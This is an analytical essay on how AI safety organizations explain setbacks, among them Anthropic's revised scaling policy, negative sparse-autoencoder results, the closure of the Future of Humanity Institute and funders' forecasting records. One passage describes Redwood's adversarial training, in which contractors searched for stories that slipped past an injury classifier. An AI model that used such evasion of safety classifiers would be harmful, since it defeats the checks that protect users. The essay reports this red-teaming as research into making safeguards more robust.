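| Rivals would carry on during a pause | Competitors' conduct | Partly a prediction, since Anthropic had not paused |

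These explanations overlap but differ in emphasis. Karnofsky wrote that it had been "a mistake" to imagine a single risk threshold early enough to keep people safe and late enough to persuade governments. In its announcement, Anthropic described the same problem by saying that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Karnofsky's wording places responsibility on those who made the mistake, while Anthropic's could describe either a misjudgment or a surprise.

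The argument about competitors also explains the change less well. In the new policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others rush ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Preparing for that situation can still be sensible. But Karnofsky had wanted the change for a year, so a recent increase in competition can explain only part of the decision.

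Ambiguous tests also explain only part of the change. They explain why crossing a threshold failed to persuade other companies and governments. But the old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise, and it did so in May 2025. Doubt about the tests made the policy more likely to require a pause and made a pause harder to justify to outsiders, but it did not prevent Anthropic from pausing.

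### Could Anthropic have foreseen the problems?

Anthropic could have foreseen the problem with competitors, because people close to the policy described it at the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had developed the general idea behind the policy with Karnofsky's help, and Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its advice. A week after the first version of Anthropic's policy took effect, METR published an introduction to such policies. In it, METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause for that case.

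Anthropic's first version, from 2023, had no such clause, only the exception for extreme emergencies. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had "always" warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes version 2.1 well, but the first version only loosely. If Anthropic's leaders already expected to drop the pause when rivals kept going, failing to write this down was a mistake even given what they knew then. If they meant to keep the promise regardless and later changed their minds, the mistake was promising more than they would be willing to do.

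A broader exception would have put less pressure on staff and rivals, because it would have given the company an easy way out of its promise. But leaving it out misleads anyone who relies on the promise. In a hypothetical case, a company thinks there is a 70% chance that its rivals will ignore safety, in which case it will not pause. An employee who takes the promise literally expects a pause whenever safeguards fall behind, when the chance is only 30%, and she might turn down another job because of that belief.

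Karnofsky had also doubted the hardest security goals from the start, because he thought no company could protect its models from the most capable states if very powerful AI came soon. He supported the goals anyway because timelines were uncertain, companies could push back, and he hoped people would "figure something out" if regulation never came. He did not expect people to treat the policies as hard commitments that were very difficult to revise.

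That is a reasonable way to write a first draft, but Anthropic presented the goals more confidently. In March 2025, introducing a table that included protection against theft by states, it wrote that its safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky had started pushing for a new policy the month before. One adviser's doubts are not the company's view, and Anthropic had not yet worked out those safeguards in detail. Still, readers that spring would have wanted to know that the person working full-time on the policy thought it needed a fundamental change.

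The political change was harder to predict, but weak regulation was an obvious possibility in 2023, and Karnofsky had considered it. He had hoped that voluntary measures would become a minimum for future laws if political support was strong, and thought they might be the best available if it was weak. The old policy was poorly designed for weak support because it had later requirements that he thought a company could not meet alone.

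Some critics say they predicted these reversals. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never given the policy any credence and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. In the Less Wrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader willing to give him credit asked where he had said so in advance. Without a dated statement, his claim is open to the same doubts about hindsight as any organization's.

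### A broken promise or a second draft?

Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Another argued that readers had expected changes to the details, not the removal of the pause, and that people had made career decisions because of it. A third objection was that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

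Karnofsky accepted part of this, writing that Anthropic was responsible for how easy it had been to get the impression that it was binding itself to a unilateral pause. But he had always seen the policy as a first version, and he thought people should judge a revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening was dishonourable. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, since this revision had taken a year of hard work.

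In the comments, Karnofsky added that his earlier projects had changed almost beyond recognition and that he would never have agreed to change only the details of this one. He suspected there was some truth in the complaints about broken promises but had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. When critics quoted an article in which he had described companies delaying development "if needed", he pointed out that the same article had recommended escape clauses. The commenter who had spoken to Anthropic's employees accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent and said his complaint was about what the employees had told him.

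Karnofsky's published reservations are therefore a better defence of him than of Anthropic, whose first policy did not contain them. Private assurances from staff may also have gone further than the policy's text. Outsiders can't check those conversations, so the number of people the company misled is unknown. Karnofsky is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, which gives him a personal stake in how readers judge the company.

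In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted several of the successes Anthropic claimed but added two faults to its list. He thought the company had not prepared actively enough for level 4 and had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The first fault matters for the excuse that the higher requirements were impossible, because a company that invests too little in a goal will also fail to reach it, and it is hard for outsiders to tell the two cases apart.

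Others questioned whether the political climate was outside Anthropic's influence. One commenter argued that earlier writing by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped make a pause seem unthinkable, and that the company should now be calling loudly for one. A defender replied that publishing risks, inviting outside reviewers and setting out what the whole industry should do were already ways of encouraging regulation. As one company among many, Anthropic could not have produced strong regulation by itself. But it had hoped to influence governments through the policy, so it cannot treat their response as unrelated to its own choices.

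Karnofsky's strongest argument is that a pause might not have reduced the risk. He expected other developers to see it as an opportunity and most people to think Anthropic was overreacting, because the company could not prove that its models were dangerous. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in future. If he is right about the likely response to a pause, keeping the promise could have made the world less safe. That would justify the new policy, but it would not show that Anthropic had been right to make the promise.

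### Later versions of the policy

Anthropic partly softened the change within six weeks. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 2 April 2026, it stated that it might pause even where neither of its remaining promises required it to. It called the revisions mostly clarifications. By version 3.4, dated 8 July, it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer.

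This moves the emphasis back towards caution but does not restore the promise, because a company that would strongly consider a pause can still decide against one. Anthropic also did not revise its explanation for dropping the old commitment, and the change log still refers readers to the February announcement.

In July, Anthropic also clarified that a model would not cross the threshold for automated research if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Both remaining promises to delay depend on that threshold, so the change can determine whether they ever take effect.

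### A method that lost to a simpler one

Giving up a research method usually doesn't break a promise to anyone, and the reasons can be easier to test. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model. At each step of processing a text, a language model produces a long list of numbers, and a single number may be involved in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct this list accurately by combining as few "features" as possible from a much larger set. Researchers hope each feature will match something a person can recognize, such as legal language or an angry tone.

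In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features were useful. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. They compared the features with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. It multiplies each of the model's original numbers by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds the results to get a score.

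The probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. One that combined about 20 features handled familiar requests well but was clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar ones. The team then trained autoencoders on conversations, in case the original training text had been unsuitable, but this closed only about half the gap.

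The researchers also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original numbers, and it too did worse on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information that mattered for the task. This suggests that the fault lay in the method, or at least in the autoencoders the team could build, rather than in a poor choice of features afterwards.

The DeepMind team mostly blamed the method and its own expectations. It suspected that autoencoders miss some concepts and represent others incompletely, and thought the field had probably invested too much in them. But autoencoders had helped the researchers find flaws in datasets, and the team planned to keep them as one tool among others. An earlier study of 113 datasets had also found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods, but it was not fully independent because two members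 of the team co-wrote it.

Other researchers disagreed about what followed from the result. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder can suggest a pattern nobody had thought of. On this view, the DeepMind test was sound but measured something that autoencoders were never likely to do best. The DeepMind team had a good reason to choose such a task, because it is much easier to judge a method when the correct answers are known.

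### Redwood's overstated success

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had to correct its description of a result rather than the result itself. Its 2022 project used a language model to continue short stories and a second model, a classifier, to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and Redwood added these examples to the classifier's training data, a method called adversarial training. Redwood hoped to produce a system that, as far as it could tell, never failed.

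Adversarial training increased the time contractors needed to find a new failure from 13 minutes to 26 with a special tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. Redwood first presented this as encouraging, but later that year it acknowledged in a retrospective that it had fallen well short of its aim. The classifier still failed on some randomly chosen examples, the training had not reduced that failure rate, and some of the remaining failures were glaring. In a note added to its original announcement, Redwood also said that the tone had been too positive for "somewhat weak results".

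A careful reader could have reached a similar view from the original figures. A contractor with the tool, taking 26 minutes to find each failure, would find about 18 in an eight-hour day, compared with about 37 before the training. That is a real improvement, but far from a system that never fails. Overstating the result was a mistake given what Redwood knew at the time, but publishing the figures limited the damage.

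### What outsiders can test

When a team publishes its experiments, other researchers can test explanations that the team might confuse. Another group can train better autoencoders and repeat DeepMind's comparison to check whether its team had built them badly, or try other tasks and models to check the method itself. If autoencoders do well at discovery but badly at detection, the main error was in what people expected of them. Redwood's critics can try stronger attacks, or a simpler task than recognizing injuries in fiction. Outsiders could not run such checks on the research MIRI kept private.

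A failed replication may show only that the second team was less skilled, and a method can improve after its first supporters abandon it. The decision to drop a method also depends on how promising the alternatives look, which no single experiment can settle. But each new result makes some explanations less likely, including ones the original team preferred.

Researchers cannot directly test whether keeping Anthropic's promise would have helped, because they cannot observe how rivals, governments and customers would have responded to a pause. Another company's pause would be weak evidence, because that company would have different models and competitors and might face a different government. Some of the relevant facts are also private, such as how close Anthropic's models came to the old thresholds and how much pressure staff felt when assessing the models.

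Comparing the versions of the policy shows that the first one had a narrower exception than Karnofsky suggested. The comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders meant to keep the promise in 2023, so it can't settle whether the failure was one of competence or integrity. The term "design flaws" implies a failure of competence, which is the kinder explanation and may be the correct one.

Anthropic could make its remaining promises easier to check by defining in advance what counts as a significant lead, or as strong evidence about a competitor's safety. It says in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds and will have to use its best judgment. If it goes ahead with a highly capable model, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether it broke a promise or decided in good faith that the promise did not apply.

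## Accounts by people with different interests, and recorded forecasts

Most of the explanations so far came from people who still led their organizations and wanted to keep their donors, readers or customers. If that position affects how people explain failure, those who have closed an organization, left it or never worked there should explain it differently. They have interests of their own, so this section also looks at forecasts that staff recorded before anyone knew the results.

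### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects, including the risks of AI. It had about 40 staff at its peak. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, stopped it from raising money and hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

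Anders Sandberg, one of the Future of Humanity Institute's longest-serving researchers, warned in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that his history of the institute would "not be unbiased, nor complete". Like others who wrote closing reports, he no longer had donors to satisfy, but after 18 years there he still had a reputation to protect.

Sandberg explains FHI's closure in two ways. In his history of the final years, he describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an administrator had to read and write 308 emails to get it paid into FHI's account. In a later section on failures, he writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, badly misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure as it grew. Both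 explanations can be true, but he does not say how much each contributed.

All three of those failures concern administration. Sandberg also criticized FHI's ideas in personal reflections that appear in the discussion under Pablo's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought that FHI's researchers had perhaps developed a shared view of the world and the future that needed more constant challenge, which is a more serious fault in a research institute than poor administration.

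Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute to seek long-term funding with few restrictions, which he values above large sums, and to find friendly go-betweens in the rest of the university. FHI's own experience supports his view of large sums. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, and much of the money was still unspent when FHI closed. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and, later, its freeze. He would keep FHI's short contracts, under which roughly 30% of people got an extension. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that such contracts put off good mid-career academics, who would have to leave permanent jobs.

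Other insiders disagreed about who was mainly at fault. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many of them, and others joined the forum discussion.

| Person | Position | Main fault named |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Researcher until the closure | Faculty bureaucracy, and FHI's neglect of the relationship |
| Carrick Flynn | Former administrator who handled the 308 emails | Oxford "killed it" |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator for four years from 2011 | Bostrom's handling of the relationship with the faculty |
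| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Head of a training programme who resigned in 2021 | Bostrom's poor delegation, and his putting his own research first |
| Bostrom | Founder and director | A slow faculty with a very different culture |

Nobody in the table mainly blames their own work, although Sandberg comes closest by writing "we". Ó hÉigeartaigh's account also reflects well on him, because he believes he partly repaired the relationship while he was there. But he gave a specific example. When he arrived, staff regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted, sometimes by following a procedure it had been ignoring. He accepted that the two sides may later have been too hostile for this to work.

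If he remembers correctly, FHI knew years before the freeze of a remedy that would have taken little effort. Neglecting its relationship with the faculty after that looks like a mistake given what FHI knew at the time, even if the faculty was also at fault.

Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that every former staff member he spoke to believed the faculty had designed the freeze and other measures to throttle FHI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had worked together and had the same frustrations. The faculty's known complaints were mostly petty, such as travel without risk assessments and a guest's SIM card that FHI forgot to cancel. But FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it.

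The Global Priorities Institute, a related research group in the same faculty, outlasted FHI, which suggests that the faculty did not drive out everyone who studied such questions. But its work was closer to ordinary academic philosophy, so the comparison cannot show whether FHI's conduct or its research caused its trouble with the faculty.

Oxford's side is almost entirely missing. The university sent Ough the same short statement it had already published, which gave no specific reason for closing FHI. Bostrom said the university had told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Sandberg's history of the final years also leaves out two events. Cotton-Barratt's critical resignation letter reached the faculty against his wishes, and in 2023 the university suspended Bostrom for months while it investigated an offensive email about race that he had written in 1996. The university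 concluded that he did not hold racist views and, by his account, told him that the affair had played no part in the closure.

### The Center for AI Policy and its funders

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington. In 2025, as CAIP was losing its funding, he published a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum criticizing the people who had declined to fund it. He estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate working on US AI policy, and argued that good ideas were going unused because nobody was promoting them.

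In his last post, he criticized how funders make decisions. He had spent five years helping run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored each application against published criteria. He looked for something similar at five large AI safety funders. Open Philanthropy published the factors it considered for AI policy grants, but he could not tell how staff weighed them. He also found almost nobody at the five funders who had made grants outside effective altruism.

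In their letters, the funders put more of the responsibility on CAIP. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and thought its lobbying record too weak to justify spending scarce advocacy money on it. Longview Philanthropy wrote only that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund feared that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone. Green-Lowe replied by pointing to recent CAIP articles about the risk of extinction.

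His criticism of the process would still apply if CAIP had won the grants, since unwritten criteria are just as hard to check after a success. But it does not show that a scoring system would have favoured CAIP, and he set aside whether Open Philanthropy had judged the group correctly. Rejections by several funders are some evidence that CAIP had not made a strong case, but they were not independent, because one adviser to a funder admitted that he had mainly deferred to other people in Washington.

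Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in this explanation, because his own leadership looks better if the funders' process was bad. He also had less reason to keep quiet than an applicant who expects to ask for money again next year. Such an applicant will rarely tell five funders publicly that they are bad at their jobs, so the frankest criticism may come from people who have already been turned down. He sent the funders an advance copy and received several factual corrections, none of which he thought affected his main argument.

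### Two reviews of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing chair explained its problems in 2023, and an outsider had graded some of its early grants two years before.

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Asya Bergal, 2023) is mainly about slow decisions. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Most of its managers were busy people who gave it a few hours a week. From January 2022 to April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer, and a few waited much longer.

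Bergal had pushed for the fund to accept applications all year instead of in three rounds. She still thought this had led to good grants that other funders would have missed, but it had also added work and deadlines. She wrote that she should take "a fair share of the blame". She also blamed the reliance on part-time managers and the collapse of FTX, which had led more people to apply to the fund and made each decision harder.

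This is a mixed explanation, and her own part in it is specific enough to be useful. But she was criticizing how the fund treated applicants, and she had no particular reason to think that the quality of its grants had declined. Her figures are one reason to check whether it had, since the fund approved about 16% of applications in 2020 and 30% in the later year. The increase may be due to better applicants or a lower standard.

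Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, was more critical of the choices themselves. In a comment on the post, she wrote that managers with little time relied on their personal networks, so applicants they knew were much more likely to get money. She left because she was too busy, and stayed away partly because she had become sceptical of this way of funding. Bergal still worked at Open Philanthropy, and neither woman had to raise money for the fund any longer.

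*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere had no part in the fund's decisions. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and graded the other 23 after brief searches on Google and two forums.

| Sempere's grade | Grants | Money |
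|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. In his table, though, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, or 65% of the 17 he could assess. The six he could not assess had received more than a third of the money. Some of them may have succeeded, because his follow-up on a few grants turned up work that was unpublished or hard to find.

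The grades also depend on what the fund expected. Sempere worked out those expectations after seeing the results, so hindsight bias could have influenced him, and he doesn't explain how he did it.

Robert Miles received a $39,000 grant to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere graded the grant as more successful than expected, and Bergal later listed Miles among the fund's standout grantees. But Sempere pointed out that the grant's value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which was much harder to measure.

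The three reviewers named different causes, partly because they had different information. Bergal saw the workload, Kagan saw how managers chose people, and Sempere, from outside the fund, noticed that grantees did better when they already had experience in the work they proposed. Sempere also reviewed an earlier period, when the fund was much smaller. None of them compared the grants with what the fund's managers had privately expected. A reviewer with access to the files and no responsibility for the decisions could have done that.

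### What Open Philanthropy's staff predicted

Open Philanthropy has a better record of its expectations. Its *Internal Forecasts* explains that in early 2016 staff began writing down the probability of events that mattered to their decisions. For example, one employee gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries outside the UK by January 2018. The employee who made a prediction usually marks it true or false later, often when the grant comes up for renewal.

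By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants in all the organization's fields, not just AI. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 of those as true or false (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*).

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Overall, the staff were reasonably well calibrated. The main exception was events they were more than 90% sure of, which happened only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight such predictions, so presumably five came true. If each had a 90% chance, five or fewer would come true about 4% of the time. That suggests overconfidence, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about how grantmakers think.

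Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives every grant a 50% chance of success will be perfectly calibrated if half succeed, but the forecasts won't help a funder choose between them. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while giving 50% to everything scores 0.25.

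Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, only somewhat better than that. Prieto noted that untrained participants in the first year of a large forecasting tournament had scored about 0.21, although they answered different questions. The staff were weak at telling apart events that would happen from those that wouldn't. This is not surprising, since they made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

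The unscored predictions could change this result. Of the predictions that were due, staff had marked 115 as "not assessed" and had not yet dealt with another 487, many of them because the grant was still active. Those 487 overdue predictions amount to about 66 for every 100 scored. Suppose that, among predictions made with 70% confidence, 70 of 100 scored ones came true but only 26 of 66 overdue ones did. The true rate would then be 58%, and staff who looked perfectly calibrated would be overconfident. The error could equally go the other way, since nobody knows how the overdue predictions differ from the scored ones.

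Prieto also warned that staff were scoring their own predictions and might unconsciously choose easy questions or resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. Their long-range forecasts were about as accurate as their short-range ones, perhaps because they avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

### What a recorded forecast can settle

A recorded forecast can show what odds someone gave before the result was known. Suppose two funders each make 25 grants, and each has only five successes. Both say afterwards that they were backing long shots. Their files show that the first funder gave each grant a 20% chance and the second gave each a 60% chance, so the first expected five successes and the second expected 15. The second funder's Brier score is 0.32, worse than if it had given every grant a 50% chance. Without the files, readers would have to take both explanations equally seriously.

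Several of the earlier cases lacked recorded forecasts. MIRI's leaders gave no probability that their 2017 research programme would succeed, and the Long-Term Future Fund's published results do not show how likely its managers had thought each success was. A recorded forecast would limit how much anyone could later revise their account of what they had expected, though it would not prove that either decision was wise.

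A forecast can be accurate but address the wrong question. One example Open Philanthropy gave was an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. A funder could predict its own renewals perfectly while renewing useless projects. Scoring forecasts won't reveal that research failed to help anyone outside the grantee's circle unless someone forecast whether it would.

Open Philanthropy adds predictions to its database only after it approves a grant, so the database can't show how well staff judge the projects they reject. It also would not have helped identify the mistake Berger admitted, that the organization spent too little on technical AI safety. Longview includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant, but Green-Lowe could not tell whether it also made them for grants it turned down.

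Staff may also have reasons to misstate how likely they think success is. A reader of Prieto's study suggested that someone who wanted to persuade colleagues to back a grant might give it a 90% chance to sound confident. Staff could also give a low forecast to have an excuse for failure. Scoring discourages both, but only if somebody cares about the scores.

### Practices that follow, and what they cost

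The simplest practice is to write down the reasons for a decision when making it. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives the managers' reasoning for grants totaling $875,150 to 21 recipients, so outsiders such as Sempere could compare that reasoning with the results. Such a record might also reduce hindsight bias.

However, published reasons may leave out doubts. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote its summary. Adding a paragraph from the least enthusiastic manager would have helped later reviewers see which risks the fund had recognized.

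Writing reports also takes time away from other grants. Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports when applications overwhelmed the fund, and she still thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. She also ended the requirement that the fund disclose every grant. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money it recommended went to grants it did not publicly report. Short internal notes would take less time to write and protect applicants' privacy, but outsiders would have to trust whoever read them.

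Staff could add probabilities to those notes in as little as a minute each, and this practice has the best research behind it. Open Philanthropy cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that choosing skilled forecasters, training them and combining their forecasts can improve accuracy. When GiveWell reviewed its own forecasts, it found that its staff and the groups it worked with were often too optimistic about timelines, and it set up training for its researchers. But more accurate forecasts do not automatically produce better grants. Prieto thought that getting better at telling likely from unlikely events would take much more time per forecast, and he was unsure it would be worth it.

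Organizations can also decide in advance what would count as failure. A funder and a research group might agree to end a project if nobody outside the group has used its method within three years. The wording has to be precise. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge later. Green-Lowe thought that if he had known exactly what CAIP's donors expected in 2023, he might have turned down the work or redirected it.

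People may work towards the measure instead of the goal. One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders counted meetings with congressional officials, advocates might arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe proposed also scoring the quality of meetings, and letting staff overrule the total score if they explained why. His experience with homeless shelters only partly supports this, because an inspector can count clean beds, and he acknowledged that AI policy work gives funders very little feedback of that kind. A fixed deadline can also end a project shortly before it would have produced results, so strict criteria suit short projects better than basic research.

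Someone who did not make the decision should then review it. Ajeya Cotra's check of 80,000 Hours is the best evidence for this practice, since she found a large error that its staff had missed. Sempere's review was much cheaper and less conclusive, but some of the fund's managers found the private version at least somewhat useful. He did not publish his verdicts on most grants because a mistaken one could badly hurt the grantee, and he thought most grantees who failed had taken reasonable risks.

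Forecasts like Open Philanthropy's are harder to review independently because they are often so detailed that only the employee who made them knows how they turned out. A second person could still check a random sample by asking that employee for the evidence. Checking 100 of the 487 overdue predictions, for example, would be enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what proportion came true.
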